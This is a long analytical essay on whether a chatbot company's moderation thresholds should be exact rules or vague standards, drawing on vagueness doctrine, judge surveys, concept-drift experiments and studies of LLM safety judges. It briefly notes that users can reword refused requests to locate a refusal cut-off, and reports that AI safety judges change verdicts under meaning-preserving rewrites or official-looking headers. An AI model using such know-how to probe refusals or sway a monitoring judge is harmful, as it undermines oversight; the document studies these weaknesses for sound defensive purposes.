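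Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why someone might follow a rule even when it gives the wrong result. A restaurant owner puts up a "no dogs" sign after a dog annoys the customers. The sign keeps out well-behaved dogs and does nothing about other annoying animals. But if the waiters could admit any dog they thought harmless, the sign would add nothing to a general instruction to prevent annoyance. A rule makes a difference only if people follow it in some cases where it gives the wrong result. Those mistakes may be worth accepting if the owner doesn't trust the waiters' judgment or if customers need to know in advance whether they can bring a dog. A company with thousands of contractors reading flagged messages therefore has more reason to use a strict rule than one with five experienced investigators.

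Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) warns that strict rules can lead to hidden discretion. When a rule gives results that officials find absurd, they quietly stop enforcing it in those cases, and nobody outside can see how they choose. A reviewer told to ban everyone who writes a death threat may soon let off teenagers who write one while arguing about a video game. The written policy is still exact, but its enforcement now depends on what each reviewer finds absurd.

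### Void for vagueness

The rule of law provides a different argument for exactness. People should be able to find out what the law requires of them, and officials should not be free to decide that as they go along. In the United States, courts can strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness". The Supreme Court explained in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that a vague law may fail to give people fair notice of what it forbids and may let police, judges and juries enforce it arbitrarily.

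In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to give the police "credible and reliable" identification when asked. The Court found the law too vague because it did not specify what a person had to do to satisfy the officer. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson under the law about fifteen times in two years, but prosecutors charged him only twice and won one conviction. The Court called the need for guidelines on enforcement the more important part of the vagueness doctrine.

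A law that contains an exact number can still be too vague if it also contains an open term. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on three or more people gathering on a sidewalk and behaving in a way "annoying" to passers-by. The number was clear, but people are annoyed by different things, and the law did not specify whose annoyance counted.

Courts still tolerate a good deal of vagueness. In *Grayned*, the Court upheld a ban on noise that disturbs a school in session, because people can judge whether a noise is disrupting lessons. Whether a vague term is acceptable can also depend on what the decision-maker applies it to. The federal law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for certain crimes, including those that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to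 imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as fleeing from the police in a car, and estimate its risk. The Court struck down this part of the law, but said it did not doubt laws that apply terms such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

The Court in *Johnson* also noted that it had tried to interpret the phrase in four earlier cases without finding a consistent test. Likewise, if experienced reviewers keep disagreeing about similar conversations after several attempts to explain "credible", the company should suspect the wording as well as the training.

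### Endicott's defence of vagueness

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) and later work that a legal system cannot eliminate vagueness and should not try to. Laws have to govern conduct that varies endlessly, and a precise law can be as arbitrary as a vague one.

A vague standard can work better than an exact rule, as the law on leaving children at home shows. English law sets no minimum age, but parents commit an offence if they neglect a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering or injury. A precise law that forbade leaving any child under twelve alone would criminalise a parent who left a sensible eleven-year-old for ten minutes, but allow a parent to leave a frightened twelve-year-old for a weekend. The vague law makes parents think about the particular child, which is what lawmakers want.

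Endicott makes a strong case against the view that more precision is always better, but this doesn't show that any particular vague phrase is a good one. "Unnecessary suffering" gives a parent something to consider, while "annoying" in the Cincinnati law gave people hardly any guidance. "Credible" falls between the two. A reviewer applying it knows to ask whether a person might really carry out a threat, but not how likely that has to be.

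### What carries over to a private company

The void-for-vagueness doctrine limits governments, so a user can't rely on it to overturn a chatbot company's ban. The reasons behind the doctrine may still apply, depending on what the company does.

Fair notice matters most for account bans. Someone who loses an account, perhaps with years of work in it, can reasonably complain if the policy didn't warn them. Notice matters less for referrals to the police, since a company doesn't owe someone planning a murder advance warning of when it will call them. American law lets police stop people on "reasonable suspicion", which is an open standard. But harmless users have an interest in knowing when a company will show their private conversations to the police, and a general description of the threshold would help them.

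The worry about arbitrary enforcement applies even more strongly to companies. Lawson could challenge his arrests in court, and the Court gave its reasons in public. If a company's reviewer reports one angry teenager but not another, neither may ever learn of the decision, and no outsider can compare the two cases. This secrecy also weakens Endicott's defence as applied to companies. Vague laws become clearer as courts publish decisions and later courts follow them, but a company's "credible risk" standard becomes clearer in that way only if reviewers record their reasons and treat earlier decisions as binding.

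Kaplow says that his analysis of detail is relevant to the internal organisation of firms. He also notes that when a decision controls future conduct, as when a court locks up a dangerous person, accuracy matters more and people's knowledge of the law's details matters less. A referral is such a decision, because its main purpose is to stop a particular person, and it can succeed even if that person has never read the policy.

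One of the best reasons for leaving a rule vague is that exact rules go out of date. This reason is weaker for companies, because a company can change its policy in an afternoon, while a legislature may take years to amend a law. However, being able to change a policy so quickly also makes it easy for a company to do so without telling anyone.

### Evading a published line

Companies often defend vagueness by saying that people can stay just under an exact line once it is public. A bank customer who knows that a large cash deposit triggers a report can make several smaller ones. In the first section's example, the company did not refer the man because he had named no day or weapon. If it published those requirements, a careful planner would know what to leave out.

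How much harm people do by evading an exact rule depends on what the rule measures. If a company bans anyone who sends three death threats within thirty days, some users will stop at two, so their victims will at least receive fewer threats. If it blocks messages containing the word "bomb", users will misspell the word and get the same help as before. Evasion is worst when the rule measures only a sign of the harm and people can easily change that sign without reducing the harm.

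Keeping the threshold for refusals secret has limited value, because a user can reword a refused request until the chatbot answers, and so find the cut-off by trial and error. Flags and referrals are harder to probe because the user usually sees nothing. A company can therefore publish a description of what it refers to the police and keep the details of its detection system private. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax code but not the formula they use to choose whom to audit.

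Another defence of vagueness is that people stay well clear of a line if they don't know where it is. That works only when the uncertainty is small. Suppose users know the cut-off is between 0.45 and 0.55, with every value equally likely. Toning down a message so that its score falls from 0.50 to 0.45 reduces the chance of a flag from 50% to zero. If the cut-off could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the same change reduces the chance only to about 44%, and many users won't bother. Vagueness also deters the wrong people, because a harmless user may avoid a whole subject for fear of losing an account, while someone who sends threats for fun can open another.

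A company can also respond to evasion by adding detail. Kaplow observes that people devise complicated schemes to get around simple tax laws, and that a more complex law can save money overall if it discourages these schemes. Many countries add a general clause against tax avoidance to their exact rules. A company could likewise have an exact rule for ordinary cases and an open clause for users who are plainly trying to get around it. Reviewers would still disagree about who is "plainly trying", but in far fewer cases.

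### A directive for every case

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would only state a goal, such as keeping road deaths below a certain number. Machines would predict what conduct would achieve that goal in every situation and translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. For example, a driver might receive a speed limit set for a particular road in that night's rain.

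In Kaplow's terms, prediction makes it easy to decide even rare cases in advance, and instant communication makes it easy for people to learn the answer. The law would then fit each case as closely as a standard and be as certain as a rule. A chatbot company could in principle do the same by asking a model, for every conversation, whether the user is likely to hurt someone and having it answer yes or no. The chatbot could then warn users before they sent a message that would get them banned.

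Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology, arguing that it gives lawmakers more reason to use standards, which can adapt to new facts. The main disadvantage of standards is that people can't be sure how a court will apply them, but this uncertainty shrinks as computers get better at searching past cases and predicting decisions. On this view, a company could keep the phrase "credible threat" and give users a tool that predicts how reviewers would apply it.

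Both proposals need a measurable outcome to predict, which is hard to find for violence. Governments count road deaths, so a model can learn which speeds are dangerous. Attacks by chatbot users are extremely rare, and if the police visit a man who then hurts nobody, no one knows whether the visit stopped him or was unnecessary. The company would probably have to train its model on reviewers' past decisions instead. The model could apply "credible" more consistently than the reviewers did, but it would repeat their mistakes about who is dangerous.

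Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law*, object to this kind of proposal on rule-of-law grounds. They discuss replacing impersonal, general laws with norms that computers tailor to particular people. Under general laws, everyone can read the same text, argue about it and compare their treatment with their neighbour's. That is much harder if each person receives a separate command.

The same difficulty would arise with a company's thresholds. Nobody could read a catalogue with an answer for every possible conversation, and each model update could change thousands of answers at once. A reference set would reveal some of the changes, but people would still need a standard to decide which answers were right. Micro-directives therefore move the vague judgment without eliminating it.

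### Principles first and rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, would have people fill in the details gradually, whereas Casey and Niblett would have machines do it. They advise governments on regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A regulator could require that such systems "should be safe and secure", which is a principle, or that developers test them for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol, which is a rule. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know what developers should do.

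Schuett and colleagues stress that these are two ends of a spectrum, and that the right point may differ between requirements and change over time. They apply their framework to nine safety practices, including preventing and monitoring misuse. For each, they ask how specific the requirement should be, at most, and who should specify it.

They recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The approach should then probably become more rule-based. Their case rests on seven assumptions:

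- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks are changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators are better at assessing what companies do than at writing detailed rules.
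- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules. A regulator can therefore use the assumptions to judge when to move towards rules, for example once people understand a risk well or developers have settled on a safety practice that works.

The assumptions about regulators are the most doubtful part of the argument. A regulator with little expertise may write bad rules, but it may also fail to notice when a developer's explanation of how it meets a principle is weak. Developers would have reason to take advantage of this, since their incentives differ from the public's. The proposal therefore depends heavily on regulators gaining expertise and on outside assessors who can get the information they need.

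Governments have since moved in different directions. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes in more detail how they can do this, much as Schuett and colleagues suggested. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, including the reporting requirements that Schuett and colleagues had cited as an early step. California then passed a law in September 2025 that leaves large developers to write their own safety frameworks but sets exact deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The deadline is normally 15 days, but 24 hours if there is an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury, so developers still have to judge which deadline applies.

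A company that sets thresholds for its own reviewers is better placed to write rules than the regulators Schuett and colleagues had in mind. It can read the flagged conversations and see what its reviewers decided. Threats and stalking are also old problems, so it can draw on what police and psychologists know about them. Starting with a principle is easier to justify when the harm is new, such as an AI agent that threatens someone without its owner's knowledge. Even then, the company should have reviewers record each decision and their reasons, so that it can later base a rule on them.

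## Surveys and experiments: how people apply vague standards

The case for an open standard such as "credible risk" depends on whether the people who apply it interpret it in roughly the same way, and whether their interpretations stay the same over time. Researchers have studied agreement between people mostly by asking judges to turn legal phrases into percentages. They have studied consistency over time by having people sort hundreds of dots, faces or short texts while the mix of cases changes.

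### Putting a number on "probable cause"

American police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly in the street and the stronger "probable cause" to make an arrest. Both phrases set how strong the evidence must be before someone acts, as a company's threshold for a referral does. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, asked federal judges what level of certainty, from 0% to 100%, each of nine such phrases required. Of the 166 who gave a figure for probable cause, 52 chose 50%, 34 chose 30% or less, and 36 chose 60% or more. Their answers ranged from 10% to 90%.

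If all 166 judges agreed on a 40% chance of finding stolen goods in a house, and each applied the cut-off they wrote on their survey form, 78 would find probable cause for a search and 88 would not. By the expected-cost rule, a judge with a cut-off of 30% treats a missed search as worse than a fruitless one, while a judge with a cut-off of 60% treats the fruitless search as worse.

On average, the judges put "reasonable cause" about four points lower than "probable cause", even though the Supreme Court treats the two terms as meaning the same thing. One judge left "reasonable suspicion" blank because he had "never heard of this one".

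*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a later survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a similar form at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

| Phrase | Average, McCauliff | Average, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | Standard deviation in the later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
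| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

The judges agreed most about "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in civil cases. Courts commonly explain that phrase as anything over 50%, which probably accounts for much of the agreement. Reasonable suspicion has no such figure, and if the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of the judges would put it below 20% or above 65%.

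The average for reasonable suspicion was 12 points higher in the later survey, but this is weak evidence that the standard changed over time. McCauliff surveyed federal judges, while the later survey covered mostly state judges who happened to attend a conference.

The certainty that jurors require for proof beyond a reasonable doubt also varies, from 51% to 92% in studies cited by *Probabilities in Probable Cause and Beyond* (2010). Under American case law, probable cause requires less than 50% certainty. In *Lay judgements of the probable cause standard* (2018), 406 people read about a possible crime and decided whether an officer would be justified in searching a person, car or home. Their decisions implied that they wanted more certainty than the case law requires. Similarly, users who read that a company reports "credible" threats may assume that its reviewers require stronger evidence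 than they do.

### Agreement on real cases

Many judges disliked McCauliff's exercise. In their letters, they most often complained that percentages are misleading because the phrases call for qualitative judgments. Several thought the type of case mattered more than the phrase. A judge who writes 30% on a form may also never use that figure in court, so it is better to test whether people agree about actual cases.

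In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi studied police stops in a large American city where, after a lawsuit, lawyers review officers' written accounts of a random sample of stops to judge whether there was reasonable suspicion. The lawyers rejected one stop in which police had seen a man "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school, but accepted another in which a group of men had blocked the doorway of a Chinese food store. The plaintiffs' lawyers and the city's lawyer both judged 1,311 stops made in 2023, and they agreed on 87% of them.

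That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the plaintiffs' lawyers found reasonable suspicion in about 80% of stops across the whole sample. Two people who each approved 80% of stops at random would agree on 68% of them.

Abrams and Choi also used a language model trained on the lawyers' verdicts, and sorted the stops by how confident the model was about each one. The two sides agreed on 95.6% of the stops in the eighth where the model was most confident, but only 65.4% in the eighth where it was least confident, which produced about a third of all the disagreements.

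The lawyers represented opposing sides, which may have lowered their agreement. But a neutral law student did worse, even after several rounds of training and feedback. The student agreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers on 77% of stops and 52% of frisks (searches for weapons), the latter little better than a coin toss. Experienced police officers may do better. Nix (2023) describes a survey in which 396 officers read about traffic stops based on appeals court decisions. Their judgments about reasonable suspicion varied with the facts of each stop and broadly matched the courts' rulings.

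A company that measures agreement among its reviewers should make sure that easy cases don't inflate the result. Two reviewers who each ban 3% of users at random will agree about 94% of the time. Agreement on borderline conversations is a much better guide to whether the reviewers share a standard.

### From "likely" to a number

Intelligence agencies had the same problem decades ago. In 1951, American officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

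The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives each of its probability words a numerical range. "Very likely", for example, means above 90%. But *Legal Standards By The Numbers* summarises a survey in which 556 people put the phrase between 65% and 75%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that people across 24 countries and 17 languages read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than its scientists intended.

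The IPCC lists its ranges at the start of its reports, but readers still interpret the words inconsistently. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por proposed printing the range beside the word each time it appears. In the international study, this brought people's readings closer to the official ranges and helped them tell the terms apart. A company should likewise put the number in the sentence that reviewers apply, since they may not remember a definition from the policy's glossary.

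The range also has to suit the word. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived ranges from evidence about how people understand each phrase, and their list worked better than the IPCC's. A company that defines "credible" as "at least a 5% chance" might do better to drop the word and keep the number, because few people would naturally call a 5% chance credible.

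However, a numerical cut-off removes only part of the disagreement between reviewers. Given a 10% cut-off, two reviewers can read the same transcript and estimate the chance of violence at 3% and 30%. Reviewers also have little chance to improve their estimates, because they seldom learn what a user went on to do. Requiring reviewers to find specific facts, such as a named target, avoids the need for an estimate, but like other exact rules, it flags some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones.

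### The same evidence under different standards

Mock trials allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can give everyone the same evidence and change only the standard. In a 1985 study by Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton, which *Legal Standards By The Numbers* also summarises, changing the legal definition of the standard of proof had no effect on students' verdicts, but when the standard was stated as 51%, 71% or 91% certainty, students acquitted more often under the higher figures.

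Verbal definitions can affect how people apply a vague standard. In a 1976 study of 645 students by Norbert Kerr and colleagues, stricter and looser definitions of reasonable doubt changed verdicts in the expected direction. But the students understood the idea so differently from one another that more of the mock juries failed to reach a verdict.

Numbers don't always help either. *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions* (McKinlay, 2017) tested whether 67 law students did better at deciding a mock civil case when the instructions explained "more probable than not" as a probability of 51%. The evidence put the probability that the defendant was liable at 70%, 51% or 50.01%, so the first two figures met the 51% standard. McKinlay concluded that such evidence "still defies correct liability assignment". People may hesitate to hold someone responsible based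 on a statistic alone, however clearly the instructions state the cut-off. Reviewers could be similarly reluctant to report a user because of a classifier's score.

These experiments all varied how much certainty people needed. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, instead compared a rule with a standard in the sense that legal scholars use. They gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident to decide under either a fairly rigid rule or an open standard, and found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained the judges more. The experiment had eight versions, so fewer than eight judges on average saw each one, and it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that exact wording is enough to make decisions uniform, even among highly trained people.

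### When clear cases become rare

Even if reviewers agree today, their shared standard may move. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies that tested this, each with 21 to 91 Harvard students. In the first, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For the first 200 trials, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6% at trial 351 and stayed there.

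Students who kept seeing the original mix judged the dots at the end just as they had at the beginning. Those who saw fewer blue dots started calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The change occurred among dots that were neither clearly blue nor clearly purple.

The same thing happened with judgments closer to those of a content reviewer. In one study, 48 students looked at computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rarer, the students began to see threats in faces they had previously judged harmless. In another study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and read 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant and tell them it relieved itching, when it would actually cause it. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected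 more of the ambiguous ones.

The shift still occurred when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked students to judge the same dot the same way each time. It also occurred when they offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students, although this group's judgments shifted less than the others'. A larger reward might have reduced the shift further. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

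A reviewer's ban totals could hide a shift like this. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 conversations a day. In January, 30 contain clear threats and 20 are borderline, and the reviewer bans all 30 clear threats and 5 of the borderline conversations. By June, only 3 contain clear threats and 20 are still borderline, but the reviewer now bans all 3 clear threats and 12 of the borderline conversations. Bans have fallen from 35 a day to 15, so the company sees progress. But the chance that a borderline conversation leads to a ban has risen from 25% to 60%, although nobody has changed the policy.

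The falling number of clear cases doesn't justify this. If dangerous users become rarer, an ambiguous message is less likely to come from one, so a reviewer who estimates danger should be less willing to act on it. A reviewer who only decides whether the words amount to a threat should judge it the same way as before.

One explanation is that people judge a case partly by how it ranks among the cases they have seen recently. When most of the dots are purple, a bluish-purple one is among the bluest. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites a later study by Levari that supports this account. In that study, the shift shrank or disappeared when the remaining examples of the rare category included more extreme ones, so that ambiguous cases kept their rank. Reviewers might therefore apply their standard more consistently if they regularly saw a few very serious cases.

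### Feedback pushes the other way

Studies of visual search had found nearly the opposite. As weapons become rarer in X-ray images of luggage, people looking for them miss a larger share and become less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the findings differed because of whether people received feedback on their answers.

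In the first experiment, 51 people judged whether each dot was blue, for 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier studies. With feedback, they called fewer of them blue and even missed some of the bluest dots. A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results.

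Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often, wrongly assume they have become too strict, and try to correct for it. People with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms, because there are now more non-targets to be wrong about, and become more cautious about saying "yes".

Feedback also made people's judgments more alike, because everyone learned the experimenters' line between blue and purple, whereas without feedback they could each draw their own. In the experiment with shapes, people who did the feedback trials first did not widen their category afterwards, which suggests that the training had some lasting effect, at least over a single session.

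It is hard to predict whether a company's reviewers would come to count more or fewer conversations as threats. Most of their decisions bring no feedback, and the feedback they do get may be one-sided. Banned users can appeal, which exposes false positives, but nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous conversation. A team that hears mainly about successful appeals could start counting fewer conversations as threats, while a team that hears nothing could start counting more. News of a missed attack could lead either team to ban more users.

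Lyu and colleagues discuss an idea from medicine, where supervisors could mix cases with known answers into a radiologist's normal work and give immediate feedback on those cases. This would also suit content review, but researchers don't yet know how well occasional feedback works, and the extra cases take up reviewers' time.

### Replications and null results

Lyu and colleagues reproduced the widening effect with new participants and new shapes, although Levari was one of the researchers. Other results are less consistent. Lyu and colleagues mention a fingerprint-matching study in which people given feedback missed more matches when matches were rare, but without feedback their judgments didn't shift in either direction. Albrecht and Spektor note that the effect seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which would be odd if it were a basic feature of how people categorise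 things. They also trained a simple neural network on changing categories, and its judgments shifted in the opposite direction from those of Levari's students.

A 2022 experiment with 419 women found that, as thin bodies became more common in a series of images, participants called more of the ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology studies, repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. Its estimate was in the same direction but only about a seventh as large (0.53 against 3.85). The replicators blame the design that both studies shared, which showed participants very few bodies in the range people found ambiguous and so needed a larger sample to detect a shift. Their result is therefore only weak evidence against the effect.

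FORRT includes the original paper in a list of studies that researchers want to see repeated. The entry, *Prevalence-induced concept change*, remains an open call for collaborators on a replication with new data. The evidence that people can shift in this way is fairly good for simple images, but for written cases it rests mainly on the one study with 84 students. A company should therefore treat such shifts as a risk to check for, not as an established fact about its reviewers.

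### Criteria that change during grading

People can also change their standard because of what they learn while applying it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models grade a model's outputs and write criteria for good ones. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also taught them what their criteria should be. They added criteria and reinterpreted existing ones, with the additions coming when they saw new kinds of bad output. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

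Hart's account of rules would predict some of this, since nobody who writes a policy on chatbot answers can settle cases they have not imagined. If the writer then changes the policy on purpose, as OpenAI's researchers did when they rewrote their annotators' instructions, that isn't drift in the sense defined earlier.

Suppose a reviewer checks whether a chatbot's answers give practical help with stalking. She passes an answer that explains how long a tracking device's battery lasts. Forty answers later, she sees one that combines the same fact with advice on hiding the device in a car, and realises that battery life matters to someone who wants to follow a person for a week. She now has a reason to fail answers that give the battery life, including those she passed earlier. Another reviewer, after forty harmless answers, starts failing any that mention a tracking device. This second reviewer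 resembles the students with the dots, since nothing in the answers explains why the reviewer became stricter.

People are good at finding reasons for a judgment after they have made it, so the company can't rely on the reviewer's explanation alone. It could give the old and new cases, in random order, to a colleague who has not been reading the same queue. If the colleague also marks the battery answer as a fail once someone has pointed out the reason, the first reviewer has probably learned something. The company should then add the reason to the policy and regrade earlier cases. Otherwise, it will treat two users who did the same thing differently, depending on whether a reviewer read their conversation before or after the discovery.

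### From students to trained reviewers

The laboratory tasks differ from content review in ways that could make drift weaker or stronger. The students in Levari's experiments saw each dot or face for half a second and had no written policy. Professional reviewers can consult definitions, examples and colleagues, which should steady their judgment. But the students finished in a single session, while reviewers do the job for months, so a slow shift has more time to build up.

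The proportions at the end of Levari's studies, 4% to 6%, are realistic for a review queue. In the first section's example, 3.2% of the conversations that reached a reviewer were harmful. But the students started from a third or a half, and few review queues would ever contain so many harmful cases. A fall from 5% to 3% might have a much smaller effect, or none.

Trained people still miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu and colleagues cite studies that found this in expert radiologists and airport security staff. These studies concern missed cases, but there is no comparable evidence that experts widen a category when they get no feedback.

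The surveys of judges have the opposite weakness, because they involve real professionals but no real cases. They show that experienced people can disagree widely about how much certainty a phrase requires. The research on police stops shows that people who disagree in this way may still agree about most of what they see. Neither kind of study measures how often a company's reviewers would disagree about a threat in a chatbot conversation. A company would have to measure that on its own borderline cases, with reviewers who don't know each other's verdicts.

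## Experiments on AI judges: wording, strictness and detail

A company can also use a language model as an AI judge to apply its written policy. The judge usually gets each case in a fresh prompt, so earlier cases can't shift its standard, as they did for the students who sorted dots, or lead it to revise its criteria. This also makes AI judges easy to experiment on, because researchers can change one sentence of the policy and give the judge the same case again, whereas a human reviewer would remember the first time.

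### Strictness without a number

A typical prompt for an AI judge contains the policy, the case, and instructions on how to answer, such as "safe" or "unsafe" with a short reason. It may involve no score or cut-off. A company can make a classifier catch more cases by lowering its cut-off, say from 0.5 to 0.4. With a judge that has no cut-off, the company has to change the wording, perhaps from "a threat of violence" to "any possible threat of violence", or tell the judge what to answer when in doubt. These phrases determine how much evidence is enough, as the cut-off does for a classifier.

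With a classifier, the company can count how many past messages scored between 0.4 and 0.5 before it moves the cut-off. But nobody can tell from the words "any possible" how many of the judge's verdicts they will change, so the company has to run the judge on old cases with both wordings and compare the results.

### The same policy in other words

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran this kind of test on judges that assess AI agents. Each case recorded what a user asked an agent to do and what the agent did. The cases came from the public collections ASSEBench and R-Judge. The policy listed six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as helping with fraud. Four small, cheap models acted as judges. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 cases and the others 200 to 300.

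Three kinds of rewrite kept the policy's meaning. One original clause was "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The first rewrite changed only the grammar, for example by making the clause passive. The second used synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved the exception to the front, so the clause began by stating when sharing is acceptable. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the exceptions and the default verdict in case of doubt. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged.

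Some readers might still dispute the equivalence. The sample synonym rewrite changes "private information" to "confidential data" and "authorization" to "consent", and a lawyer could well distinguish between the terms in each pair.

A judge may also change its verdict when the prompt stays exactly the same. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, document this inconsistency in AI judges that grade generated text. Weng and colleagues saw it even with the models' temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. They therefore ran each original prompt three times, measured how often pairs of verdicts differed, and subtracted that rate:

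excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that differ between identical runs

The correction matters most for GPT-5.4-mini. Each equivalent rewrite changed about 6% to 9% of its verdicts, but 6.8% differed between identical runs anyway.

| Judge | Differ between identical runs | Excess: grammar | Excess: synonyms | Excess: moved exception | Change from strict to lenient |
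|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exception had the largest effect on Claude and DeepSeek. Weng and colleagues give DeepSeek's 9.1% as their headline figure for equivalent rewrites, although their results for Gemini include a higher one, 10.4%. Gemini's figures are less certain because the researchers' program often could not read its replies. Counting every unreadable reply as a changed verdict would raise Gemini's excess flip rate for all equivalent rewrites from 7.6% to 26.6%. A company that uses an AI judge therefore needs to specify what happens when the judge gives no usable answer.

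In one case, an agent had republished copyrighted public health material, and human annotators labeled this safe. DeepSeek also labeled it safe in all three runs with the original policy and after the grammar rewrite. After the synonym rewrite and the moved exception, DeepSeek labeled it unsafe because the agent had not verified permission to use the material, although none of the policy's six rules mentions copyright.

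When the researchers added irrelevant details to the prompt, such as a version number and a review date, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Those figures include random variation, but the direction suggests that an official-looking header can make a judge slightly stricter. A company should therefore retest its judge after any edit to the prompt, even one that only tidies the text.

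### From strict to lenient

Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy. The strict one used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one used phrases such as "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and told the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of the four small judges' verdicts. Of the 398 verdicts that changed, all but one went from unsafe to safe.

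The judges clearly responded to the policy, but the experiment changed the adjectives and the default verdict together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A company that wants a small adjustment should change one at a time.

AI judges' verdicts change worryingly often when the policy wording changes. ASSEBench gives each case a strict and a lenient human label, which differ in only about a tenth of cases. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if its two labels agree. Switching policies changed 30% to 68% of the judges' verdicts on clear cases. The comparison is rough because the human labellers worked from different instructions, but it suggests that changing a few words can affect an AI judge's verdicts much more than a similar change affects people's.

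In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the smallest effect of a real change in strictness was about three times the largest effect of a rewrite that kept the policy's meaning. These figures don't support their conclusion that the judges respond to both with "comparable strength". Still, a company that changes its policy's strictness and layout together won't know which change altered a particular verdict.

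They also report that 18% to 43% of the flips after equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. That share includes flips that random variation would have caused anyway, and it depends on how many clear cases the researchers chose to test. The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is better evidence. It ranged from 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini to 6.5% for Gemini's readable replies, so rewording changes some verdicts that should be obvious, but not many.

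### A larger judge and the Judge Card

GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model that Weng and colleagues tested on 200 cases, did much better. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than identical runs did, while the lenient policy changed 59% of them, all in the expected direction. The researchers still count it as partly unreliable because 31% of its flips after equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. But random variation could explain those flips, since rewriting didn't increase the overall flip rate.

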